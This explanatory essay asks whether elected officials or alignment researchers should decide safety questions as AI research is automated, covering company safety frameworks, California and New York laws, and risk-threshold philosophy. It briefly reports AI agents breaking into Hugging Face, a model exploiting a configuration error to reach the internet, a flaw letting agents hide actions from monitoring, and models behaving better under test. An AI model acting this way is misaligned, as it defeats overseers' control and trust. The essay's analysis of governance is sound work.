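# Who should make safety decisions when AI research is being automated: elected politicians or alignment researchers?

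## What has to be decided when AI systems do AI research?

The companies that build the most capable AI now use their own systems for a good part of the research and engineering behind the next ones. At many points, someone has to decide whether the work is safe enough to continue. These decisions include whether to keep training a model, who may use it, whether to release it to the public, and whether to withdraw it later. In practice, company executives make most of them. Arguments about who should make them usually weigh elected politicians, who answer to the public that bears the risk, against alignment researchers, who study whether AI systems do what people intend and understand the systems better.

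A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Its developer trains it by adjusting billions of internal numbers until it performs well, which takes an enormous amount of processing power, or "compute". Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is checking. Most of the difficulty is in making sure it does so unchecked, because a system that behaves well only when observed will pass tests it should fail.

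*When AI Builds AI*, a report by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) on an expert workshop held in July 2025, uses "AI R&D" to mean the scientific and engineering work that improves the capabilities of AI systems. It counts any use of AI that speeds up this work as automation. A narrower meaning matters more for the question of authority, in which AI systems themselves do the research and engineering that companies need to make new AI systems. This kind of automation depends on internal deployment, which is a company's use of its own model before or without releasing it publicly. A law that applied only when a model went on sale would miss nearly all of this automation.

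### How automated research could bring the next model sooner

To develop a new generation of models, researchers think up improvements, write evaluations to judge them, build the software to test them at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and combine the most successful ideas in one large training run. This is roughly how OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, describes the process in *Research acceleration* (2026).

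If a model can do some of those jobs, such as writing the test software, researchers can run more experiments in a week and find useful ideas sooner, so the next model arrives earlier. That model is also better at research than its predecessor, so it takes over more of the work, and its own successor may arrive earlier still. At its extreme, this process becomes what the field calls recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its successor with no human involvement.

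The tasks that AI doesn't speed up limit how much faster research can get. If AI does 80% of the work ten times faster and the other 20% takes as long as before, a 100-day project takes 28 days, a speed-up of about 3.6. Even infinitely fast AI could not push the speed-up past 5. Engineers call this Amdahl's law, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says it has already run into it. Claude now writes so much of the company's code that human review has become the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. That is an awkward bottleneck for safety, because the slow step is also the one where a person looks at the work. Compute is another limit, since an experiment needs chips however quickly someone writes the code for it.

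MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, gave the best-known argument that growth in research labour done by AI could overwhelm such limits. They estimated that the cost of running a model of given ability falls about tenfold a year, while the compute available for running models grows about 2.5 times. Together, these trends increase the research labour done by AI about 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by less than 5%. As long as AI does little of the work, its growth barely affects the total. But if AI and human effort were equal one year, the total would be about thirteen times larger the next. The calculation assumes that the trends of early 2025 hold until AI reaches parity with human researchers. It covers only the amount of labour, and it is harder to estimate how much progress the extra labour would produce with chips in short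 supply.

Experts disagree about how far the automation of AI research will go. Some participants at the CSET workshop thought a dramatic acceleration was possible and could lead to extremely risky systems, while others saw AI research tools as a mundane extension of the software that programmers already use. The Decoder reports that Anthropic sketches three futures: the trend stalls, efficiency keeps rising while people still set the direction, or AI reaches full recursive self-improvement. Anthropic places itself on the second path and considers a stall unlikely.

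### How far automation has gone

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", its term for a system that completes clearly specified pieces of research under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. The company relies heavily on agents, AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks with many steps. By mid-August its research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work.

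Agent hours are a poor measure of research, though, as OpenAI's figures show. Over the preceding six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. OpenAI says people still set research priorities and "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems".

Eleven days later, Anthropic published a different kind of measure. The company rates each piece of its AI R&D on a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, where AI "leads", a model does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. AI at least "collaborates" in more than 90% of the work, meaning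 it does large chunks under close direction. Anthropic found that none of the work was fully autonomous.

According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and had Claude models investigate how staff carried out each type of task. A separate Claude model then graded Claude's share of the work. Because Claude models were assessing Claude, there is good reason not to rely on the exact figure of 26%. Much of the supervision is also automated. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents are at work on Anthropic's busiest internal platform at any one time. Monitoring software flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a human.

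Neither company's headline figure measures how much faster the research goes. Anthropic said in a public risk report in August 2026 that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in a confidential version, where its central estimate was just below two and it thought it plausible that the true figure was higher.

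An outside check followed in November. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, spent eleven weeks working with Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence is an index of combined benchmark scores. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the index had grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

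That interval understates the uncertainty. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable ways of doing the analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic employees in informal polls thought the newest internal model made them about twelve times as productive, but METR treated those answers as very weak evidence. Individual productivity also differs from company speed because, by Amdahl's law, the parts of the work that AI doesn't speed up limit the overall gain.

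Almost all of these are the companies' own measurements of themselves. METR took no payment, but it worked from data that Anthropic chose to share, and Anthropic had the right to redact what METR published. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers speed up. That is a serious reason, but outsiders still have to take METR's word for what the removed evidence showed.

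METR also reviewed what Anthropic had written about these risks in August. In the *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR staff agree with the company that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but think it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Specialists with access to much the same data could therefore disagree about whether a threshold had been crossed, so it may matter a good deal who decides.

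### The decisions

One decision is whether to continue a training run. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and had compromised OpenAI's own research infrastructure. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and the developer rewards good results. Some workloads resumed under stronger controls while others stayed off.

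Internal deployment raises a separate problem because a model can do harm, or a great deal of research, before any customer has seen it. On 7 August, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its model Astra might have reached the level of hacking ability the company classes as critical. OpenAI kept using Astra, but only in research environments with higher security.

Another decision is whether to release a model to the public. Much of the speed-up that METR described came from models that the public could not use at the time. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October 2026, and METR identifies them only as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. For each, someone had to choose between releasing it, holding it back and keeping it as an in-house research tool.

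A developer or a government can still decide to restrict or withdraw a model after its release. In June 2026, for example, the US government suspended a model that its developer had released.

The broadest decision is how fast the whole field should move, and no single company can make it. Anthropic wants a verifiable international mechanism for slowing or pausing frontier development, and argues that a pause by one company alone would only change who leads. According to Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, about 1,300 employees of AI companies have asked the US government to back an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI development.

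Pace needs separate treatment because restricting one model, however strictly, may do little to slow a company down. OpenAI's experience in August is a small example. In the week after it restricted Astra, the computing hardware allotted to Astra-class training fell by a further 59.2%. Researchers found other uses for the chips, and the allotment to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop.

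### Who could make them

Four groups might hold this power. Alignment researchers work in companies, independent institutes and government bodies. Company executives control the budgets, chips and staff. Elected officials, meaning legislators and heads of government, can make rules that bind every company in their country. The fourth group is unelected officials, both those whom elected officials appoint and the career officials who stay on when governments change. Some of them already test frontier models at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute.

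A choice between politicians and researchers leaves out company executives. An alignment researcher inside a company can advise against a training run, but unless the company has given that person a veto, an executive may go ahead anyway. Taking a decision away from politicians therefore doesn't give it to researchers. In the United States, companies have kept most of these decisions. The Trump administration has encouraged them to police themselves on safety, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The groups also overlap. Sam McCandlish, who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, is one of its founders, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in the same month that he defended its redactions.

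The case for elected officials starts from who bears the risk. If a model helps a criminal shut down a hospital network, or escapes its developer's control, the harm falls on people who never agreed to the risk and may gain nothing from it. How much danger to accept, and for whose benefit, is a question about what those people want, and expertise in training methods does not answer it. Voters can remove a legislator who answers it badly, but not an alignment researcher or a chief executive. OpenAI accepts this principle, at least on paper. It says that whether and how to proceed towards recursive self-improvement must depend in part on "informed democratic choices about the benefits and risks".

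Those who would rather trust researchers argue first that the decision-maker has to understand the evidence, which is technical, new and easy to misread. Most of it is held inside the companies, and ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a statement in which McCandlish concedes that policymakers struggle to get a clear view of it. METR's staff had eleven weeks and unusual access, yet both they and Anthropic's researchers remained unsure how to interpret much of what they saw. A minister with a briefing paper would do worse. Being elected does not enable someone to tell an aligned model from one that merely behaves well during tests, and a proper mandate to approve a dangerous model does not make it safe. Technical people inside the companies also do not always argue for going faster. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own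 work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for a voluntary slowdown and for mandatory safety rules.

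## Who makes these decisions today?

At Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, researchers test the models and report the dangers, and executives decide what to do about them. At a few points, someone other than the chief executive can stop a release, and there a researcher might make the decision instead of only advising on it.

Each company describes its procedure in a safety framework, a public document that lists the capabilities the company considers dangerous and the precautions it plans to take when a model has them. The companies write these frameworks themselves and can revise them. Anthropic issued five versions of its framework between February and July 2026.

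### From test results to a signature

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's own specialists assess its models and draft a Risk Report. The report must cover what the models can do, how they behave, which safeguards are in place, and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. Colleagues look for weaknesses in the draft, and outside experts usually comment on it. The report and comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. They decide whether the assessment is good enough and what the company will do with the model. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally learn of the decision afterwards.

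At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer comes closest to being a researcher who makes these decisions. The job includes approving decisions to develop or deploy a model. Its first two holders, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan, were both scientists, but they were also co-founders of the company and so close to its commercial interests. The policy does not require the officer to have a research background, and it has no rule for resolving disagreements between the officer and the chief executive.

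The trust is supposed to hold Anthropic to its mission. Its members own no shares. In July, Anthropic (2026) announced that Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, had joined them. Anthropic designed the trust in 2023 to choose a growing share of the company's directors, eventually a majority, though a large enough majority of shareholders could change this. The trust's powers over a single release are small. It can require an outside review of a Risk Report, and it approves the choice of reviewers.

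The board and the trust must both approve a Risk Report only when the decision to go ahead depends heavily on what Anthropic calls marginal risk, the argument that its models add little to the danger other developers' models already create. An outside review is required if the trust requests one. Otherwise, it is required only if a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version of the report omits too much for readers to judge it. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes that threshold as a very high bar.

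Anthropic has loose deadlines for reporting on models it uses only in-house. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, not with each model. If it concludes that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed publicly, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. The next Risk Report then describes how the company decided to use the model. By then the model may have been doing research for weeks, and outsiders can read the company's reasons only after the decision has taken effect.

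At OpenAI, specialists have an advisory role. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, recommends which safeguards to require. Under the framework's April 2025 text, the chief executive or someone he designates can accept or reject the recommendation, and the board can reverse that decision.

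OpenAI's board does this work through its Safety and Security Committee. Peters reported in *OpenAI is launching an 'independent' safety board* that the committee can delay a launch. Its chair, Zico Kolter, is a professor of machine learning. More recently, the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the company, appointed Paul Christiano to the committee. Christiano is one of the best-known alignment researchers and has worked on AI testing for the US government. Both men have research backgrounds, but they serve on the committee as directors, and it oversees decisions that management has already made. The company's alignment staff have no comparable power.

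Google DeepMind assigns the decision to committees. When a model reaches a critical capability level, the company's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls for a safety case, which is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The September 2025 version extended this to some large-scale internal deployments. Company governance bodies then judge whether the case is adequate. The February 2025 version gave examples of these bodies, including an AGI Safety Council led by Shane Legg, a co-founder and research scientist. Google DeepMind has said the council analyses risks and recommends safety measures, which sounds advisory. The framework doesn't specify which person would make the final decision on a disputed release.

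### How the procedures worked under pressure

In November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Within five days Altman was back, and three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats. The episode suggests that a legal right to overrule the chief executive may give a board little real power when the staff take his side. It is poor evidence of what would happen if a board tried to block a dangerous model, because a law firm's review later concluded that the dismissal had not arisen from concerns about product safety.

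Six months later OpenAI broke up its superalignment team, which it had created to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. When it formed the team, the company promised it a fifth of the compute secured by that point. Jan Leike, who co-led the team until he resigned, said his researchers had struggled to get compute and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products".

OpenAI later announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that its Safety and Security Committee would become an independent committee of the board. The elected attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained further terms when they allowed OpenAI to restructure in 2025. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, directors must now consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they make safety and security decisions. This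 is one of the few cases where elected officials have shaped how a company makes such decisions, and they did it without judging any model themselves.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop training a model that reached certain thresholds unless the company could be sure the model would be safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive explaining that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead".

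Two weeks before it loosened its rules, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6, then its newest model, did not cross an important threshold for AI research. It added that crossing the threshold was becoming hard to rule out with confidence, and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to make a written case about the risks of misalignment, but would not automatically have led to a pause.

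The new policy commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. The first is when it has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that the model is safe, and Anthropic has not yet matched them. Otherwise, it may pause but has not promised to. The commitments don't cover the most likely situation, a close race in which some competitors are careless.

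Under the current policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The people the pledge was meant to restrain can therefore propose removing it. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had broken promises others had relied on and had made future agreements between companies and governments harder. He also gave it credit for admitting the change openly and in advance.

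Anthropic has since adjusted the threshold for automated research too. A model crosses it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. In July Anthropic specified that steady overall progress would not count, even if it would have been dramatically slower without AI tools, explaining that the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway acceleration. That aim is sensible, but the company still estimates its own speed and decides what counts as too fast. METR later estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which shows how close such a judgement could be. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relays a Financial Times report from November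 that Anthropic had activated part of the policy.

In August 2026, OpenAI halted some reinforcement learning for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face. In September, it paused training of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI then set teams of agents to try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

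OpenAI announced these as company decisions, without crediting a particular officer or committee. It also decided on its own when to end the September pause. Three weeks after training resumed, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitoring. OpenAI told the two nonprofits it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

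Researchers seem to have had more influence over GPT-6.1 Astra, a model whose release OpenAI shelved in late September. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announes delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the decision to OpenAI researchers' safety concerns about unauthorised behaviour. This is one line in a television station's list of incidents, so it doesn't establish how the company reached its decision. If it is accurate, the researchers' advice was enough to stop a flagship release, though under the framework management could have rejected it.

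Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company was delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no particular incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic will extend it if safety work has not progressed enough by January. Anthropic's shares, which had been listed eleven days before the announcement, rose 15.9% on the day it was made.

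The delay is evidence that a company can slow down before anything has gone wrong, but it depended on what its executives thought they would lose by waiting a few extra weeks. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that Anthropic would stop altogether if it believed that AI could not be built safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objected that Amodei had given no reason to think the company would recognise that point and then act on it. Amodei himself says, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

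### What California and New York require

Two state laws now make parts of this voluntary system mandatory. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, but most of its requirements apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of specified kinds.

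When such a developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models it uses internally, so SB 53 is relevant to automated research before any release. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

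New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the ban was dropped in negotiations between the governor and the legislature. Even under the ban, the developer would have been the first to judge whether its model was too dangerous.

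Neither law requires a company to get permission before releasing a model. A developer that follows its published framework, discloses a serious risk and releases the model anyway may have done everything that SB 53 asks. The state learns more about the decision but does not make it. (Federal review before release is a separate matter, and so is the European Union's AI Act.)

Companies can also keep their legal promises separate from their voluntary ones. Anthropic deals with SB 53 in separate compliance documents, and Mowshowitz complains that it wrote one submission for the law and another "for real". OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how it meets legal requirements, while its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond them. If a promise appears only in the voluntary document, California's attorney general may be unable to enforce it.

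### What a researcher who disagrees can do

Researchers at Anthropic can object to a Risk Report in writing, and their comments go with it to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, then to the board and the trust. At least 200 employees receive the final report without redactions, so they could challenge a misleading public version. Staff can anonymously report violations of the company's own policy, and at least one person who can receive these reports is an executive outside the Responsible Scaling Officer's chain of command. Complaints about the officer can go to a board member. Anthropic promises to protect those who report from retaliation.

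However, this channel is for breaches of the policy. If the two decision-makers read a careful report, follow every step and accept a risk that its author thinks is reckless, they have broken no rule and the author has no breach to report. The yearly outside review of Anthropic's compliance would not catch the problem either, because it covers procedure, not the substance of the decisions.

SB 53 gives broader protection to employees, including some researchers, whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. An engineer who works on making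 models more capable and notices the same danger may not be covered, and may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. RAISE has no equivalent section, so staff in New York depend on that state's general labour law.

Even a protected warning may not stop a release. SB 53 lets the attorney general seek penalties for violations, but not approve or refuse models. A researcher can also resign and speak publicly, but then loses access to the evidence and must still keep trade secrets. Until 2024, OpenAI also used its exit papers to threaten departing employees with the loss of their equity if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. It abandoned the practice after Vox revealed it in May of that year. Anthropic's policy now rules out non-disparagement terms that would prevent staff from raising safety concerns.

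Employees have more leverage when they act together, because a developer cannot easily replace hundreds of specialists at once. After OpenAI's board removed the chief executive in 2023, staff got him reinstated by threatening to leave.

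## Which part of a safety decision is technical, and which part is a value judgement?

Suppose a company has trained a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. Hospitals could use it to repair their systems, and criminals could use it to break into them. The company can release the model now or spend three months adding safeguards. To choose well, it needs to know what the model can do and how likely severe harm is. It also has to weigh how bad the harm would be against the good an earlier release would do, and decide how much risk it may impose on patients without their consent.

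Tests can help estimate how likely harm is, but they can't determine how much risk a company should be allowed to impose on strangers. Weighing harm against benefit is partly technical. Analysts can estimate how many operations a break-in at one hospital would delay, but it is a value judgement how many delayed operations are acceptable in exchange for fixing other hospitals' software sooner.

### A release rule with numbers

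Let p be the probability that releasing the model now causes severe harm, L the size of the loss if it does, and B the benefit of releasing now instead of in three months. The expected loss is pL, the average loss if the company could repeat the same gamble many times. A simple rule is to release now if pL is less than B, or equivalently, if p is below the threshold B/L.

Two advisers can agree that p is 1% and still disagree about whether to release the model. One thinks the loss would be 50 times the benefit, so her threshold is 2% and she would release it. The other thinks the loss would be 200 times the benefit, so his threshold is 0.5% and he would hold it back. Evidence could narrow this gap if they disagree about how many hospitals would lose their records. If they agree on that and still differ, they are weighing the same consequences differently, and more testing won't help.

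Two advisers might both think the loss would be 100 times the benefit, and so share a threshold of 1%, but disagree about p. If one estimates it at 0.3% and the other at 3%, the first would release the model and the second would hold it. Evidence could in principle settle this dispute. The company could hire people to attack copies of hospital networks with and without the model, and see how much it helps them.

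Both disputes look the same from the outside, since one adviser wants to release the model and the other doesn't. A recommendation is also a poor guide to how dangerous an adviser thinks a model is. An adviser who puts p at 0.3% and the loss at 400 times the benefit has a threshold of 0.25% and would hold the model back. One who puts p at 3% and the loss at 20 times the benefit has a threshold of 5% and would release it. When researchers call for a pause, or an executive calls a model safe enough, listeners need both the estimate and the threshold to know which one they disagree with.

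The rule also ignores who gains and who loses. It subtracts one total from another as if the same person received both, but the company and its customers may get most of B while hospital patients may suffer most of L. Koessler and colleagues (2024) point out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that any choice of criterion may reflect an ethical viewpoint, though people rarely make it explicit. A limit on estimated risk best fits a concern for overall welfare. A regulator who cared more about individual rights might allow a risk only if the people exposed to it had consented. Rules can also combine both concerns. For example, US oil and gas facilities have to meet stricter limits for places such as schools, hospitals and prisons.

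### Deciding how much evidence is enough

So far p looks like a purely technical quantity, which researchers could estimate without any view about values. Philosophers have argued about this since the middle of the last century. The main argument against it concerns inductive risk, the risk of being wrong when one accepts or rejects a hypothesis. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, put it roughly like this:

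1. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job.
2. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely.
3. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis has therefore decided that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be, in an ethical sense.
5. So scientists make value judgements in the course of doing science.

We want much more evidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner also wondered how probable the Manhattan Project's scientists had required it to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in that form.

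AI companies face the same choice when they decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one, but it was a close call. Given the same evidence, a company more worried about missing a dangerous model than about burdening a harmless one could have treated the threshold as crossed.

The best-known reply disputes the first premise. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, argued that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses rather than accept or reject them, and leave the decision to whoever has to act. His example was a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus. The evidence that it is safe might be good enough for a vet who wants to inoculate a monkey, but not for a doctor who wants to inoculate a child. A single verdict of safe or unsafe would be wrong for one of them, but if the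 scientist reports a probability, each can apply their own threshold.

One finding about an AI model often informs several decisions. A 1% chance that the model will tamper with code might be tolerable where an engineer reviews every change, and far too high where the model works unattended on its successor. A tester who certifies the model as "safe" has chosen between those uses without saying so.

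Rudner had anticipated this reply. He said that to report a probability of 1% is to accept the hypothesis that the probability is 1%, which again requires a value judgement. This argument seems hasty, because a person can be 1% confident of something without first accepting a hypothesis about her own confidence. Jeffrey still considered it one of the most serious difficulties for his view. He also conceded that scientists had no satisfactory theory for assigning such probabilities, and that using one would be hard in practice.

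The reply runs into trouble in practice. Official advice often has to use fixed categories, such as OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" levels, so a tester whose opinion is a matter of degree must still choose one. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers.

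### Values inside the estimate

Even an honestly reported probability depends on earlier choices. *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) traces such choices through research on whether dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, cause cancer. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of rats that had been given dioxin for two years. Pathologists examined the same slides of the female rats' livers for the original study, for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and at the paper industry's request in 1990, and they counted a different number of tumours each time. The seven pathologists in 1990 disagreed about how to classify what they saw and settled it by majority vote. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after their count.

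A pathologist who calls every doubtful slide harmless will rarely raise a false alarm but will miss some cancers, which tends to produce rules that are too weak. Calling every doubtful slide cancerous has the opposite effect and tends to produce rules that are too strict. A pathologist who knows this has to consider which mistake is worse, but the regulator who receives the final count never sees that choice.

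AI testers classify doubtful cases too. Suppose they give a model 1,000 tasks and read the records. In three tasks, the model clearly tried to disable its monitoring. In another 27, it changed the monitoring settings, perhaps deliberately and perhaps by mistake. The rate is 0.3% if the testers count only the clear cases and 3% if they count all 30. An estimate of p that rose in proportion would cross a 1% threshold. The two advisers whose dispute seemed purely factual might therefore have read the same 1,000 records and classified the doubtful cases differently.

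Douglas argues that the cost of a mistake can affect how much evidence a scientist demands, but that wanting a result, for political or any other reasons, is never evidence for it. Values also matter less as the uncertainty shrinks. If those 27 cases clearly weren't accidents, the testers wouldn't need to weigh the consequences of misclassifying them.

### Questions that science can ask but not answer

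Some uncertainty won't shrink soon enough to help with a safety decision. Weinberg (1972), in *Science and Trans-Science*, used "trans-science" for questions of fact that scientists can state clearly but cannot answer. One of his examples was whether a small dose of radiation (150 millirems) raises the mutation rate in mice by half a per cent. Testing this directly at 95% confidence would take about 8 billion mice.

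Another was the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident, which engineers put at around one in ten million per reactor per year. They got such figures by listing the ways a reactor could fail and combining the failure rates of its parts. But they could not prove that the list was complete, and checking the estimate directly would have required running about 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years.

Tests can show how often an AI model will fail only if they resemble real use. If a model completes n independent tasks without a failure, statisticians can be 95% confident that its true failure rate on such tasks is below about 3/n. Three million clean runs would therefore put the rate below about one in a million, and a company can automate that many short tests. But a model may behave better when it recognises a test, and nobody can reproduce in advance the conditions in which a model much more capable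 than today's would run a laboratory's research.

One reader wrote to the journal *Minerva*, in a letter also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, to object that Weinberg had mixed questions scientists can never answer with questions they cannot answer yet. The distinction matters for AI because better tools for examining a model's internal workings might one day show whether it is concealing a goal, but counting past cases will never give the probability of a disaster that could happen only once.

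People give numbers for such probabilities anyway. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 272 experts, who considered a future in which companies and governments adopt cost-effective precautions. For five of the 24 risks they assessed, they still put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%. Many frameworks for managing risk would treat 10% over five years as intolerable. The experts' combined estimates agreed with those on forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten, which is some reassurance about a 10% risk but not much help with a 1% threshold: a factor of ten also separates 0.3% from 3%. (How well alignment researchers in particular estimate p needs evidence of its own.)

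Weinberg thought scientists had a duty to tell the public where their science ended, but noticed that those with a position to defend often found this hard. He favoured formal hearings for questions beyond the limits of science, where experts on opposing sides would be cross-examined. He thought the decision had to be political when people disagreed about values.

### Where values enter risk thresholds and safety cases

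Regulators of older technologies often state acceptable risk as a number. Koessler and colleagues cite the US aviation standard, under which the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In Britain's nuclear industry, a risk of killing a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that the Federal Aviation Administration, not aircraft manufacturers, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

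AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead, because it is easier to test what a model can do than to estimate how much harm will follow. The harm also depends on how many people want to misuse the model and how well potential victims can defend themselves. A company that picks a capability level is therefore guessing at those factors and judging how much harm is tolerable, usually without stating either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored OpenAI's framework at 0% for consulting the public or regulators about acceptable risk, because it found no evidence that the company had asked them.

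Vague wording in a safety rule leaves the value judgement to the people who apply it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) criticises phrases such as "meaningful uplift", meaning significant help to someone building a biological weapon, because they lack the numbers needed to enforce them consistently. Someone must then decide, after the test results are in, how much help is too much, and that may be a tester who never expected to set policy.

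*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes comparable limits for all companies, with the limits for misuse based on expected harm. This would make it much easier to see when one company tolerates more risk than another, but the limits would still involve value judgements. For example, a certainty of 100 deaths and a 1% chance of 10,000 deaths have the same expected harm, yet a government might reasonably be stricter about the second because a society recovers less easily from a large disaster. The proposal handles automated AI research separately, which seems right because much of the danger there comes from later models that nobody has built or tested.

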